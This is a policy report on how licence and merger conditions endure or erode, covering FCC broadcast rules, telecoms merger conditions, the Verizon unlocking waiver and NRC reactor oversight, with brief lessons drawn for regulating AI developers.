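In 1978 the National Association of Broadcasters, the industry's trade body, asked the FCC to drop four requirements for radio: limits on advertising, guidelines for non-entertainment programmes, programme logs and ascertainment. The FCC received about 20,000 public comments, many from people who feared that religious or minority programmes would disappear. It dropped all four requirements early in 1981, according to museum.tv's *Deregulation of Radio*. Instead, stations had to list, once a year, five to ten issues of local importance and the programmes they had broadcast about them. After a court sent part of the decision back, the FCC required the lists every quarter.

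Capture would be hard to prove here by Carpenter and Moss's standard, even though the industry got everything it asked for. Many of the FCC's own staff already thought the rules were outdated, because the number of radio stations had grown from 681 in 1927 to about 9,000 and a listener who wanted news could usually find it on another station. According to museum.tv, the evidence is inconclusive on whether ending the rules changed radio in ways that competition would not have.

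The FCC kept its programme rules for television until 1984, but it stopped routinely checking compliance with them in 1981. That May it replaced the licence renewal file, which for some stations had filled a box, with a postcard containing five questions. These covered equal employment, other media interests, foreign ownership, the licensee's character and whether the public file was complete, but not programmes. The FCC said that the change "does not alter the substance of licensee obligations to serve the public interest".

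The FCC planned to make up for the missing information by sending something close to the old long form to a random 5% of stations, inspecting others on site, investigating complaints and relying on the public to read the stations' files. It then exempted commercial radio from the long form. That removed about 8,100 of the 10,400 licensees, so roughly 1% of all licensees would receive the form each year. It also cut the planned rate of random inspections from 16% of stations a year to 10%.

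Citizen groups sued and lost in the D.C. Circuit in *Black Citizens for a Fair Media v. Federal Communications Commission* (1983). Judge Robert Bork wrote for the majority that the FCC could presume a station was serving the public interest unless someone showed otherwise. He accepted that "public silence supports an inference" of compliance, though not a conclusive one. He also thought that random audits would deter even unaudited stations, because none could know which stations the FCC would pick. Judge Wright dissented, arguing that the statute required the FCC to make a finding on each application and that it could not do so without looking at each station's programmes.

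The majority's argument was reasonable on the facts before it. Television stations' public files still held programme logs, records of ascertainment and written promises about future programmes, and Bork called this enough for the public to review a station's performance. A year later the FCC abolished ascertainment and programme logs for television too, removing the checks the court had relied on when it upheld the loss of another.

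GAO, like the industry, had supported sampling. In 1979 it recommended random audits and calculated that a sample of 385 stations could estimate the compliance rate of all commercial stations to within five percentage points. But GAO also wanted auditors to visit stations and members of the public to be able to petition for revocation at any time. The 1981 scheme included sampling but not the right to petition. A sample large enough to measure compliance across an industry may still give each company little reason to worry about being audited.

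### How many stations lost their licences

Between 1934 and 1979 the FCC revoked 31 commercial broadcasting licences and refused to renew 77, by GAO's count. The total of 108 averages between two and three a year. GAO attributed the losses to egregious misconduct.

GAO also counted every sanction in fiscal years 1975 to 1977, when the old renewal files were still in use, and found that about 5% of stations received one.

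| Sanction, 1975–77 | Number |
|---|---|
| Fine | 360 |
| Renewal for a shorter term | 36 |
| Refusal to renew | 23 |
| Revocation | 2 |

The FCC was then reviewing about 3,000 renewals a year, so it refused roughly one in 390. At that rate, a typical station renewing every three years would have had about a 2.5% chance of being refused over thirty years. A station that broke the rules was more likely than average to be refused, but nobody knows how much more likely, because the FCC did not know how many stations were breaking them.

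Refusals to renew a licence have stayed rare, and the process can take years. In 2007 a contestant died after a water-drinking competition run by a Sacramento radio station. The FCC ordered a hearing on the station's renewal in 2016, and the owner gave up the licence the following year.

Longer licence terms gave regulators fewer occasions to refuse a station's renewal. The maximum term had been three years since 1927, and until 1939 regulators granted only one year at a time to weed out unfit licensees. Congress raised the maximum in 1981 to five years for television and seven for radio, and in 1996 to eight years for both. A station now comes up for renewal fewer than four times in thirty years, down from ten. Even if the FCC had gone on refusing one renewal in 390, a station's risk of losing its licence over thirty years would have fallen to about 1%.

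Station managers had wanted a longer licence term for years. In GAO's survey, 77% were dissatisfied with the three-year term, but only about a fifth said it had seriously affected their planning of new facilities, and only 8% said it had seriously affected hiring and keeping staff.

A company could once also apply for a licence that a rival already held. The FCC was supposed to choose the better applicant, but from 1951 it strongly favoured the station already on the air. It reasonably worried, as Gold explains, that an owner who might lose the licence after three years would invest less and chase short-term profit. It made exceptions, and in 1980 it refused to renew the licences of three television stations owned by the General Tire & Rubber Company, which cost the company an estimated $300 million.

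Broadcasters wanted the FCC to consider challengers for a licence only after finding the existing licensee unfit. A bill to require this failed in 1969 after citizen groups attacked it as a way to protect white owners. The FCC adopted a similar policy in 1970, and the D.C. Circuit struck it down in 1971. Congress made the change in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, with hardly any of the earlier controversy. Weingast's theory predicts this outcome when an industry stays interested in an issue longer than the public does, as broadcasters had over those 27 years.

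### A rule that came back

Children's television is the clearest case of a condition that returned after the FCC had ended it. In 1974 the FCC declared that stations had a special obligation to children, but it did not set a number of hours. In 1979 it reported that self-regulation was not working. New commissioners then took office, and in 1984, under the chairman Mark Fowler, the FCC repealed the 1974 policy, arguing that the market would provide children's programming. The industry's voluntary limits on advertising to children had already ended in 1982, when the National Association of Broadcasters abandoned its code after the Justice Department successfully challenged another part of it under antitrust law.

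Critics said that children's programmes had declined sharply and that more of them were tied to toys. Congress responded with the Children's Television Act of 1990, which capped advertising during children's programmes and told the FCC to consider children's educational needs when deciding on renewals. The FCC later added a guideline of three hours a week. As under the old programme guidelines, stations that met the figure qualified for routine renewal and the rest had to go before the full Commission.

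In 2019 the FCC weakened the guideline but kept the total number of hours. It let stations count up to 52 hours a year of one-off specials and short items, move some of their regular programmes from the main channel to a secondary one, and report once a year instead of every quarter. Because Congress had put the underlying duty in a statute, the commissioners could not abolish it as their predecessors had done in 1984, but they could still decide how much stations had to do to meet it.

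### What lasted, and why

Congress requires a station that gives or sells airtime to one candidate to offer the same to the candidate's opponents. This condition has probably lasted because the candidates it helps notice when an opponent gets more airtime, and some of them are members of Congress, who can keep it in law. Members have also given themselves a right to the station's lowest advertising rate in the weeks before an election.

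Congress and the FCC have narrowed the equal-time rule when they disliked its results. In 1959 Lar Daly, who was running against Chicago's mayor, Richard Daley, demanded free airtime because a station's evening news had shown the mayor at a ceremony. Congress exempted news programmes from the rule later that year. In 1975 the FCC extended the exemption to candidates' debates.

A criminal statute backs the limits on indecency, and the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to enforce them in 1978. The FCC doesn't need audits to find violations, because listeners can hear them and complain. By contrast, nobody outside an AI company would notice if the company skipped a laboratory test for biological-weapons risk.

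The public file, by contrast, survived because it costs stations little and the FCC needed it to justify dropping other checks. But its contents have become thin. In 2026 the FCC had to remind stations that an entry must briefly describe the issue covered and that a single word is not enough.

The general duty has outlasted nearly all the specific ones. It is in the statute, so only Congress can remove it, whereas the commissioners could repeal ascertainment, the logs and the Fairness Doctrine by vote. A specific rule also costs companies money every year, which gives them a continuing reason to fight it. The general duty costs them almost nothing in years when the FCC does not use it, so broadcasters have had little reason to spend money on getting rid of it. They may even have a reason to keep it, because it is the usual justification for letting them use valuable frequencies free of charge,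 and GAO discussed in 1979 whether they should pay.

### The revival of 2026

On 28 April 2026 the FCC ordered Disney to apply early to renew the licences of its eight ABC stations, including those in New York and Los Angeles. The licences had between two and five years left. The FCC had made a similar demand of a smaller company, Bridge News, the day before.

A month later the FCC (2026) published a notice reminding all broadcasters of their duty to the public. It defended the original bargain of a scarce channel in return for public service, and stressed that stations pay nothing for their channels, which are very valuable. An auction that moved television frequencies to wireless broadband raised $19.8 billion in 2017. A station that fails in its duty may lose its licence to someone who will do better. The FCC also pointed out that the duty applies when a company sells a station as well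 as when it renews a licence.

This reading of the law is fairly strong. *Red Lion* still stands, and the FCC is relying on its predecessors' statement in 1981 that they were changing the paperwork and leaving the obligation alone. It now says that ending ascertainment and the requirements to make programmes locally and keep a studio in the community did not diminish that obligation. The argument from scarcity is weaker than it was in 1969, since viewers now have cable and the internet. Its defenders reply that more people still want broadcasting licences than can have them.

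ABC objects mainly to how the FCC has used the duty. In September 2025 Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, publicly threatened action over remarks by Jimmy Kimmel, an ABC late-night host. Disney and ABC sued the FCC in August 2026, alleging "a retaliatory campaign", according to CBS News' *Disney and ABC sue FCC over early license renewals*. The FCC replied in September that its investigation of discrimination at Disney was not a pretext, according to Law360's *FCC Denies Retaliatory Pretext In ABC License Renewal Probe*. ABC answered that an inquiry into hiring could not justify threatening eight licences, according to Law360's *FCC Using 'Excuses' To Threaten Licenses, ABC Says*.

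The investigation shows how the purpose of a condition can change. The FCC introduced its equal employment rules partly to get stations to recruit more women and minorities. Carr opened the investigation in 2025 to examine whether Disney's efforts to promote diversity were themselves discriminatory. The text of a ban on discrimination can support either use, and the regulator's leaders decide which one to pursue.

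The public has taken part on a scale that the judges in the WLBT case probably did not expect. By late July the FCC had received more than 150,000 comments on the renewals. Over 100,000 of them had arrived in the previous 30 days, and most of those supported the stations (Winslow, 2026, *Comments on FCC License Renewals for ABC Stations Top 150,000*). Several advocacy groups and ABC viewers used their right to petition to ask the FCC to refuse the renewals if Disney made a deal with it to keep the stations, apparently because they feared a private bargain more than losing the stations (Law360, *ABC Viewers Seek License Denials If Disney Cuts FCC Deal*).

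In August a judge declined to hold a hearing by the date ABC wanted (Jacobson, *Does Denial Of ABC's Expedited Hearing Ask Aid FCC Fight?*, 2026). In late November the court granted a preliminary injunction that halted the FCC's early review of ABC's station licences (Radio & Television Business Report, *Court Ruling Halts FCC Early License Review of ABC Stations*, 2026). It found that Disney and ABC were likely to succeed in their claim of retaliation (*Judge Blocks FCC's Early Review of ABC Station Licenses*, 2026). The ruling is provisional, but it supports the objection that officials were using a vague duty as political leverage.

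The FCC's rules let it call in a licence renewal early, without first finding a breach, whenever it considers the application essential to a hearing or investigation. This is a very loose condition for enforcement, and it allowed the FCC to pressure ABC for seven months before a court intervened. Under the old programme guidelines, a station that broadcast enough news could be fairly sure of a routine renewal, even if the chairman disliked its comedians.

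The purpose of the duty's most prominent use in decades is therefore disputed in court. The duty's vagueness helped it last and also let later officials choose its purpose.

### Britain's numerical quotas

Britain took the opposite approach with its Channel 3 licences, most of which belong to the broadcaster ITV. Many of the licence conditions are numerical, such as minimum hours of news or a minimum share of programmes made outside London. A minister who disliked a programme would find it hard to use such a quota against the company, because anyone can check whether the company has met it.

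The quotas depended on what the licences were worth. The companies had accepted the quotas in return for scarce analogue frequencies, which lost their value as viewers moved to digital television. ITV could then plausibly threaten to hand its licences back and broadcast without the obligations. Ofcom, the communications regulator, weighed the cost of the quotas against the remaining benefits of the licence and reduced several quotas. In 2009 it cut the share of programmes that ITV had to make outside London from 50% to 35% and required fewer regional programmes.

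Ofcom diluted these conditions in public, after consultation, and anyone could see how much viewers had lost. The loss was harder to see with the American postcard renewal, because the FCC maintained that nothing of substance had changed. Ofcom renewed the Channel 3 licences in 2024 for another ten years, with quotas still attached.

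## Case history: telecoms licences and merger approvals

ITV could bargain its quotas down because its licence was losing value. American telecoms companies have more often accepted conditions to get something valuable, such as a merger or a block of radio spectrum, and tried to loosen the conditions once they had it. In the four cases below, regulators used different methods to keep some power over the company afterwards.

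| Case | Main duty | Trigger | Monitor | End date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comcast–NBCUniversal, 2011 | Sell programmes to rivals on fair terms, and broadband without television | Rival's demand for arbitration, or FCC investigation | Rivals, and Comcast's annual reports | Seven years for most conditions | One settlement, then expiry on schedule |
| Charter–Time Warner Cable, 2016 | Limits on charges, cheap broadband for poor households, new cables | FCC investigation | FCC, using Charter's reports | Up to seven years | Court struck down two conditions in 2020 |
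| Section 271, 1996 | Open the local telephone network to competitors | Refusal of entry, then missed service targets | State regulators, using monthly data | None for the checklist | Companies entered and paid for poor service, and the FCC revoked no approval |
| C-block spectrum, 2008 | Let customers take their phones to other networks | Complaint or FCC investigation | Customers and rivals | None | FCC loosened the duty in 2019 and waived it for Verizon in 2026 |

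### Comcast and NBCUniversal

In January 2011 Comcast, the largest American cable company, won permission to take control of NBCUniversal, which owned the NBC network, many cable channels and a film studio. Rival distributors needed NBCUniversal's programmes, and Comcast now had a reason to withhold them or charge more for them. The Justice Department and the FCC together imposed more than 150 conditions, according to Axios' *Comcast-NBC merger conditions expire, raising anti-competitive fears*.

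The FCC's *Conditions* (2011) lasted seven years unless they stated otherwise. Comcast had to extend its broadband network by 1,500 miles a year for three years and offer broadband to poor families for $9.95 a month for three school years. It also had to add ten independent channels in stages. Duties like these are easy to check because they have a number and a date.

A fair price for a television channel is much harder to define, so the FCC let rival distributors start enforcement by demanding arbitration when they could not agree terms with Comcast. Each side submitted one final offer, and the arbitrator had to pick whichever was closer to fair market value, which gave both sides a reason to make a moderate offer. A distributor whose contract had run out could keep showing the channels during the dispute. A distributor with 600,000 subscribers or fewer recovered its legal costs if it won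 and did not have to pay Comcast's if it lost.

Comcast published an annual report on its own compliance. It could also ask the FCC to relax any condition that had become unduly burdensome or that changed circumstances had made unnecessary. The conditions gave rivals and the public no matching right to ask for stricter terms.

The FCC's main enforcement action concerned a requirement that Comcast offer broadband of at least 6 megabits per second, without television, for no more than $49.95 a month, and advertise it as prominently as its bundles. Comcast launched the service on time in February 2011. The FCC then received information suggesting that customers might have trouble finding it, and sent its first formal questions at the end of March. According to the FCC's *Comcast Corporation* (2012), some of the price lists that Comcast sent to customers omitted the service. Comcast replied that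 it had to include the service only in lists on call-centre screens, a reading the FCC's staff rejected.

Comcast and the FCC settled in June 2012. Comcast paid $800,000, which was about eight minutes of revenue for a company then taking in more than $50 billion a year. It also agreed to keep the price limit for a fourth year, until February 2015, which probably mattered more to customers. This was the first time the FCC had extended a merger condition, according to Fox Business' *Comcast to Shell Out $800K to Resolve FCC Probe*. In return, the FCC dismissed related complaints from third parties and promised not to use its findings to question Comcast's fitness to hold licences unless new evidence emerged.

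As the seven years ran out, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the Justice Department to consider extending the conditions or breaking up the company. Activist groups also wanted an extension. After the conditions lapsed, FCC commissioner Mignon Clyburn joined Blumenthal in calling for new ones, but they had little chance of persuading the Republicans who then ran the FCC, according to Next TV's *Clyburn, Blumenthal Call for Return of Comcast/NBCU Conditions*. Comcast answered that nobody had challenged any of its six annual compliance reports. However, the FCC had settled an investigation into Comcast's compliance during the same period, which weakens that evidence.

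The FCC's conditions on the Comcast-NBCU merger expired on 20 January 2018, and the Justice Department's expired that September. The Justice Department wrote to Comcast that it would keep monitoring how the company distributed its programmes, and asked to be told of any changes (Eggerton, in *DOJ Cautions Comcast as NBCU Programming Conditions Sunset*). The FCC's general rules on access to programmes still applied, but rivals had lost their special right to arbitration.

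It is hard to tell how much changed after the conditions expired. Comcast said it did not expect to alter its business practices, and it had already kept its cheap broadband programme going beyond the required three years. One analyst quoted by Axios thought the end of the conditions would not be "like flipping a light switch". The American Cable Association, which represents smaller cable companies, asked the Justice Department in November 2018 to investigate. It said Comcast had delayed complying with some conditions and now had even less reason to restrain itself. But it offered mostly predictions and its members' fears about what had happened since the expiry.

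Bolema (2018), in *Revisiting the Comcast/NBCU Merger*, published by the free-market Free State Foundation, argues that such complaints deserve scepticism because they come from competitors. He adds that online video had given viewers so many alternatives that Comcast could no longer gain much by withholding its channels. His main example is a 2014 dispute in which the satellite company DirecTV dropped the Weather Channel, part-owned by NBCUniversal, and Comcast eventually accepted a lower price. The growth of online video is a good reason to doubt that the conditions were still needed in 2018, but the Weather Channel dispute is poor evidence that they were unnecessary, because they were in force at the time and may have weakened Comcast's bargaining position.

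Most of these conditions did fairly well on the four tests of survival for seven years and then expired as planned. A fixed term suited a fast-changing market, but it also meant that the conditions would lapse without any action by Comcast unless someone persuaded a new set of officials to keep them.

### Charter and the conditions nobody defended

In May 2016 the FCC approved a merger of the cable companies Charter, Time Warner Cable and Bright House. Four of the conditions it set later came before a court. The FCC barred Charter from charging online video companies for access to its broadband customers, and from charging those customers by the amount of data they used. It also required Charter to offer steeply discounted broadband to poor households and to build new cable lines.

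Charter had accepted the conditions and did not sue. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a group that campaigns against regulation, and four individuals challenged them by asking the FCC to reconsider in 2016. According to CEI's *CEI v FCC Appellants Initial Brief* (2019), the FCC missed a 90-day deadline to answer and rejected the petition only in September 2018, after CEI had gone to court to force a decision.

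To sue in federal court, a person must show that the thing they object to has harmed them and that a ruling could put it right, a requirement called standing. Three of the individuals were Charter customers whose bills had risen shortly after the merger. They argued that Charter had raised prices to make up for what the conditions cost it. In *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. FCC*, the D.C. Circuit (2020) accepted this argument for two conditions, the ban on charging video companies and the discount for poor households.

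The FCC argued only that the customers lacked standing. Its chairman by then was Ajit Pai, who had voted against the merger order in 2016. Because the FCC had not defended the two conditions as lawful, the court struck them down once it found that the customers had standing. One judge dissented on standing and expressed no view on whether the conditions were lawful, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *CEI, John France, Daniel Frank, Jean-Claude Gruffat and Charles Haywood v. FCC*.

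So a condition can end because a later regulator will not defend it. By staying silent, the FCC avoided having to repeal the two conditions itself, which would have required it to explain why it had changed its mind and let the conditions' supporters challenge that explanation in court. The procedures that McCubbins, Noll and Weingast expected to bind later officials apply when an agency makes a decision, and they are of little use when it declines to argue.

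Others could have asked to join the case and defend the conditions, but nobody had by the time CEI filed its opening brief in January 2019. The ban on access charges saved online video companies money, but they may have thought the case too weak to be worth the expense. Poor households that benefited from the discount were even less likely to hire lawyers, which fits Olson's account of scattered beneficiaries.

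The two remaining conditions stayed in force, as TV Technology's *Charter Free to Charge Streaming Video Companies Interconnect Fees* reports, but the court had not ruled that they were lawful. *D.C. Circuit Casts Doubt on FCC’s Authority to Impose Merger Conditions*, a note by the law firm Cooley, explains that the customers could not challenge them because the court thought Charter was unlikely to charge by data use even if allowed to, and Charter had already spent the money on new lines. Removing the conditions would therefore have made little difference to anyone's bill, so they survived the lawsuit.

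In 2020, Charter separately asked the FCC to release it early from its remaining duty on data charges. It withdrew the request in January 2021, as control of the FCC was about to change. That change of administration may have preserved the condition, though an earlier one had left two others undefended.

The court also doubted whether the FCC had the power to impose such conditions. Congress had authorised it to review licence transfers, and the discount for poor households neither repaired a harm caused by the merger nor added to its benefits. Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, describes what critics call "regulation by condition", in which an agency gets a company to volunteer for duties that the agency has never imposed on the industry by a general rule. The criticism is fair, and it also matters for whether a condition lasts. A company rarely sues over a duty it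 volunteered for, but its customers might, and their chances improve the further the duty strays from the statute. If Congress writes the duty into the statute, a later regulator can still neglect it but has much less room to concede that it was never lawful.

### Section 271 and the price of entry

Until 1984 AT&T ran most of the American telephone system. Its break-up that year created seven regional Bell companies, which kept their local monopolies but could not sell long-distance service. Section 271 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 let a Bell company sell long-distance service to its own local customers, one state at a time, once it had satisfied the FCC that it met a fourteen-point checklist for opening its local network. Among other things, the company had to connect its network to competitors' networks, lease telephone lines to competitors and let customers keep their numbers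 when they switched.

Competitors that leased lines from a Bell company depended on it to process their orders and repair faults, so it could drive away their customers just by being slow. In New York, the state regulator had the consultancy KPMG test Bell Atlantic's ordering systems before the company applied. Hewlett-Packard posed as a competitor and placed orders.

The FCC refused the Bell companies' first five applications in 1997 and 1998. The refusals took nothing away from customers, since the companies were not yet selling the service. Bell Atlantic won the first approval, for New York, in December 1999. By the end of 2003 the Bell companies had approval throughout their territories.

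Regulators worried that a company would let its service to competitors deteriorate once it had won approval, which they called "backsliding". If a company stopped meeting the conditions, the FCC could order it to fix the problem, fine it, or suspend or revoke the approval. The first test came early in 2000, within weeks of Bell Atlantic's approval in New York, when the company's systems there lost track of large numbers of orders from competitors. Bell Atlantic settled with the FCC that March, agreeing to pay $3 million and up to $24 million more if it did not improve. Its performance recovered over the following months.

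The FCC never suspended or revoked an approval. Doing so would have cut off people who had just chosen a Bell company for long-distance calls. The New York episode does not prove that service generally got worse after entry. Before-and-after comparisons are difficult because the companies began to face a new kind of penalty at about the time they entered.

That penalty was an automatic payment. State regulators approved performance plans that listed measures such as the share of repairs finished on time. Each month the company compared how well it served competitors with how well it served its own customers, or with a fixed target where it had no comparable service of its own. If the service to competitors fell short by more than chance would explain, the company owed them money, usually as a credit on their bills. Under some plans it also paid the state. No official had to open an investigation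 or prove that the company had meant to cause harm.

Suppose a Bell company misses 5% of repair appointments with its own customers and 8% of those with a competitor's customers. A plan might measure the gap with

z = (q − p) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m)]

where p is the share missed for the company's own customers, q is the share missed for the competitor's, and n and m are the numbers of appointments for the competitor and the company. A common threshold for payment was a z of about 1.65, which random variation alone would exceed about one time in twenty. With 1,000 appointments for the competitor and 50,000 for the company, z is about 4.3 and the company pays. If the competitor had only 50 appointments, the same gap would give a z of about 1.0 and no payment. The test protected the company from paying for bad luck, but it also gave small competitors less protection than large ones.

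Bell Atlantic's plan in New York put up to $269 million a year at risk, more than a third of the company's net return from local service in the state. That limit was high enough to matter, but once a company reaches any annual limit, further bad service that year costs it nothing extra.

Automatic payments for late repairs could not stop courts and regulators from changing the Bell companies' duties, and were worth little to competitors that left the market. In 2004 a federal appeals court threw out much of the FCC's list of network parts that Bell companies had to lease to competitors at low regulated prices. In 2005 the FCC stopped requiring them to lease switching, the equipment that routes calls, at those prices. Many competitors had relied on it to serve households. The two largest, AT&T and MCI, had by then agreed to sell themselves to Bell companies.

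### Verizon's unlocked phones

In 2007 the FCC attached conditions to the sale of the C block, a band of radio spectrum that television stations were about to vacate as analogue broadcasting ended. The buyer could not use software to lock phones to its own network, and it had to let customers use the devices and applications of their choice.

Verizon sued to overturn the rules, then dropped the case and bought most of the C-block licences in the 2008 auction. The C block sold for about $0.76 per megahertz per person covered, against about $2.68 for the neighbouring B block, which carried no such rules. The rules probably lowered the price Verizon paid, but they explain only part of the gap because the blocks also differed in other ways, including the size of the areas they covered.

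The FCC enforced the rules at least once. After a complaint that Verizon had asked Google to remove apps that let customers share a phone's internet connection with a laptop, Verizon paid $1.25 million in 2012 and agreed to stop.

In 2019 Verizon asked the FCC to let it lock new phones for 60 days. It reported losing almost 210,000 phones to fraud in 2018, up from about 155,000 the year before. Verizon first argued that the rule against locking phones already allowed temporary locks. The FCC rejected that reading but granted a waiver in *Service Rules for the 698-746, 747-762 and 777-792 MHz Bands* (2019). Few customers changed networks within 60 days, so the delay looked like a small concession, and even Public Knowledge, a consumer group, supported it. T-Mobile objected that the delay would "eviscerate" the rule, but the FCC answered that apart from the delay the rule "remains fully in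 place".

In 2021 Verizon bought TracFone, which sold prepaid phone service to about 20 million customers. As part of the deal, Verizon agreed to unlock TracFone's phones after 60 days too, instead of the year TracFone had waited. In May 2025 Verizon asked the FCC to release it from both the spectrum rule and that promise.

The FCC's January 2026 order granted Verizon's request. The company estimated that it lost 784,703 phones to fraud in 2023 and said that fraud had risen by about 55% after TracFone moved to the shorter lock. Seven state attorneys general and several police organisations supported the request. Opponents pointed out that companies with much longer locks also reported a lot of fraud, and that Britain and Canada had banned locking without a meaningful rise in fraud. The FCC set the foreign evidence aside because the case was only about Verizon.

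The fraud was probably real, since prepaid phones sold below cost are an obvious target. But nearly all the figures came from Verizon, and the rise in fraud followed its purchase of TracFone, which it chose to make knowing that the rule would apply. During the merger review, Verizon had warned that unlocking TracFone's phones carried this risk. The FCC could have refused or reshaped the merger in 2021, but by 2025 it had little to bargain with.

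The order also excused a change Verizon had made before getting the waiver. The company had tightened its policy on unlocking TracFone phones, and some commenters said this broke the 2019 terms. The FCC disagreed and found that Verizon's losses warranted the change.

Some opponents argued that Verizon had bought the spectrum at a discount and should keep following the rule attached to it. The FCC replied that the company had followed the rule for 18 years, longer than the first term of the licences, and so would not receive a windfall. That reasoning comes close to treating the condition as an obligation that a company can finish meeting, although the 2007 rule set no end date.

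The FCC also thought it unfair that Verizon was the only nationwide company under the rule. Any company that accepts a condition its rivals do not share can make this argument, and it becomes more persuasive as people forget what the company received in exchange. Fairness could equally have been a reason to extend the rule to everyone, which the FCC had proposed in 2024 but has not adopted.

Verizon promised to follow the industry's voluntary code in place of the rule. The code lets a company keep a prepaid phone locked for up to a year, and a phone bought on instalments locked until the customer has paid it off. Customers generally have to ask for their phones to be unlocked. Public Knowledge called the code vague and complained that nobody enforces it. The waiver lasts until the FCC decides on an approach for the whole industry, so Verizon benefits if the FCC delays.

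A group of rural phone companies had warned that other companies would ask for the same treatment as Verizon, but the FCC declined to consider the point. Less than six weeks later, Appalachian Wireless, a small company that leases C-block spectrum from Verizon in Kentucky, applied. The FCC granted its request in June 2026, partly on the grounds that it would be anomalous to excuse Verizon but not a company leasing from it. The original rule is still in the federal code, but Verizon, which holds nine of the twelve C-block licences, no longer has to follow the rule's ban on locking phones.

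Techdirt's *Corruption Showdown* (2026) calls the waiver blatant regulatory capture. That is not proven by Carpenter and Moss's standard, since the police groups and attorneys general gave the FCC a public-interest reason to grant it. The same article reports an unexpected revival of support for unlocking. SpaceX, which wants to expand in mobile service, joined smaller companies in asking for a rule unlocking every company's phones after 180 days. Three Republican senators also backed the idea.

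As of 3 December 2026, supporters were still asking the FCC for an unlocking rule. EchoStar and five other organisations had filed a new request for a 180-day rule on 30 November, according to *EchoStar, Consumer Groups Urge FCC to Require Phone Unlocking After 180 Days* (Keith, 2026). Such a rule would cover far more phones than the C-block condition did, but would let carriers keep them locked for three times as long as Verizon could from 2019. It would also have the support of wealthy companies, which the old condition lacked when Verizon asked for its waiver.

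### Keeping some leverage after entry

Section 271 withheld the companies' reward until they had done most of the required work, whereas Comcast, Charter and Verizon received their licences or merger approvals first and had to do the work afterwards. Withholding the reward gave the regulator a threat it was willing to carry out, as its five refusals showed. However, a company could still pass the test and then do worse later.

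Regulators kept some leverage over the Bell companies because the companies had to apply in each state separately. After New York, Bell Atlantic still wanted approval in Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and elsewhere, so a bad record in one state could hurt its application in the next. That leverage ended with the last approval in 2003. Comcast had a similar reason to comply with its NBCUniversal conditions while it hoped for another merger. When it tried to buy Time Warner Cable in 2014, opponents cited its record under those conditions, and it abandoned the bid the following year. A regulator that approves each new AI model separately would have similar leverage for as long as developers wanted to release new models.

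Automatic penalties help because the regulator doesn't have to choose whether to act. A penalty that is certain only has to exceed what the company saves by serving competitors badly. If the chance of being penalised is 10%, the penalty has to exceed ten times that amount. The FCC's settlements with Comcast and Verizon were small, and each followed an investigation the FCC could have chosen not to open.

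Automatic penalties work only as well as the measurements they rely on. Regulators had to audit the monthly figures because the Bell companies produced them. A company also had little reason to improve anything the plan did not measure. Telephone repairs suited automatic penalties because they happened thousands of times a month and anyone could tell whether a technician had turned up. An AI regulator could automatically fine a developer for each day a safety report was late, but not for running a test that was too easy, because someone would first have to judge how hard the test should have been.

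## Case history: nuclear, hydropower and water licences

Some nuclear safety conditions, like the Bell companies' automatic payments, take effect without an investigation, because the regulator decides in advance which equipment must work for a reactor to keep running. Nuclear power is the closest precedent for licensing frontier AI, because its licence conditions exist mainly to prevent rare, very large accidents.

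### Limits that shut a reactor down

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a power reactor for up to 40 years and can renew the licence for 20 years at a time. Every operating licence includes technical specifications, which set the plant's operating limits. These typically require two emergency diesel generators to power the cooling pumps if the grid fails. If one generator breaks down, the operators commonly have 72 hours to repair it before they must start shutting the reactor down. They can restart the reactor once the generator works. A reactor selling 1,000 megawatts at $40 a megawatt-hour loses about $1 million in sales for each day it is off.

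A company needs the NRC's approval to change a technical specification, though it can ask the NRC not to enforce one for a short time. In the 1990s the NRC let companies move many of the less important limits out of the specifications and into documents they could revise themselves. It later let companies calculate their own repair deadlines at some plants, up to 30 days, from an estimate of the risk. This was reasonable engineering, since shutting a reactor down carries some risk and a fixed deadline can rush a repair, but it made compliance depend more on the company's own calculations.

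The NRC also stations resident inspectors at the plants full time, usually at least two to a site. They can enter the control room unannounced and watch tests. The NRC generally reassigns them within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

Inspectors on site don't guarantee that the regulator will act. Resident NRC inspectors worked at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, throughout the years when leaking acid was corroding the lid of its reactor. In 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks at the plant and drafted an order to shut it by the end of the year for an inspection. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that the acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid, leaving about a centimetre of steel lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay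 largely to spare the company expense.

The NRC has been tougher when the failing was obvious. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and it stayed shut for about two years. A temporary shutdown is easier to order than revoking a licence, because the plant and its workforce remain in place.

### What Three Mile Island added

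Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had no resident inspector in March 1979, when one of its reactors partly melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for about a year. It then put inspectors at every site and required better control rooms, training on simulators, an engineering adviser on each shift and emergency plans for everyone within about ten miles. In 1980 Congress raised the maximum fine from $5,000 to $100,000 per violation.

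The companies also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. They had seen that an accident at one badly run plant could close all the others, so each had a reason to want its competitors to be safe. Stigler's theory does not easily explain why an industry would pay for stricter standards. However, the institute kept its reports confidential, and the NRC still had to enforce the law.

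Many of the conditions added after the accident are still in force, and the ones the NRC removed were mostly narrow. Around 2000 it let plants remove equipment for taking samples after an accident. In 2003 it stopped requiring devices to remove hydrogen because it had concluded that they would do little in the worst accidents, but it kept other hydrogen controls where they mattered more. The NRC seems to have been correcting hasty rules, although the changes also saved the companies money.

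Fire protection fared worse. In 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks started a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The NRC issued detailed fire rules in 1980, then granted plants hundreds of exemptions over the following decades. Some exemptions reflected real differences between old buildings, but there were so many that the published rules were a poor guide to how well any particular plant was protected.

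The requirement for emergency plans gave state and local governments a say in nuclear licensing. On Long Island, Suffolk County decided in 1983 that nobody could safely evacuate the area around the new Shoreham plant, and the county and New York State refused to take part in planning. The NRC could not make the state cooperate, so in 1987 it changed its rules to let it approve a plan written by the company alone, and in 1989 it granted Shoreham a full licence. By then the owner had agreed with the state to close the plant, which had cost more than $5 billion and never operated commercially.

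### A cost test for new conditions

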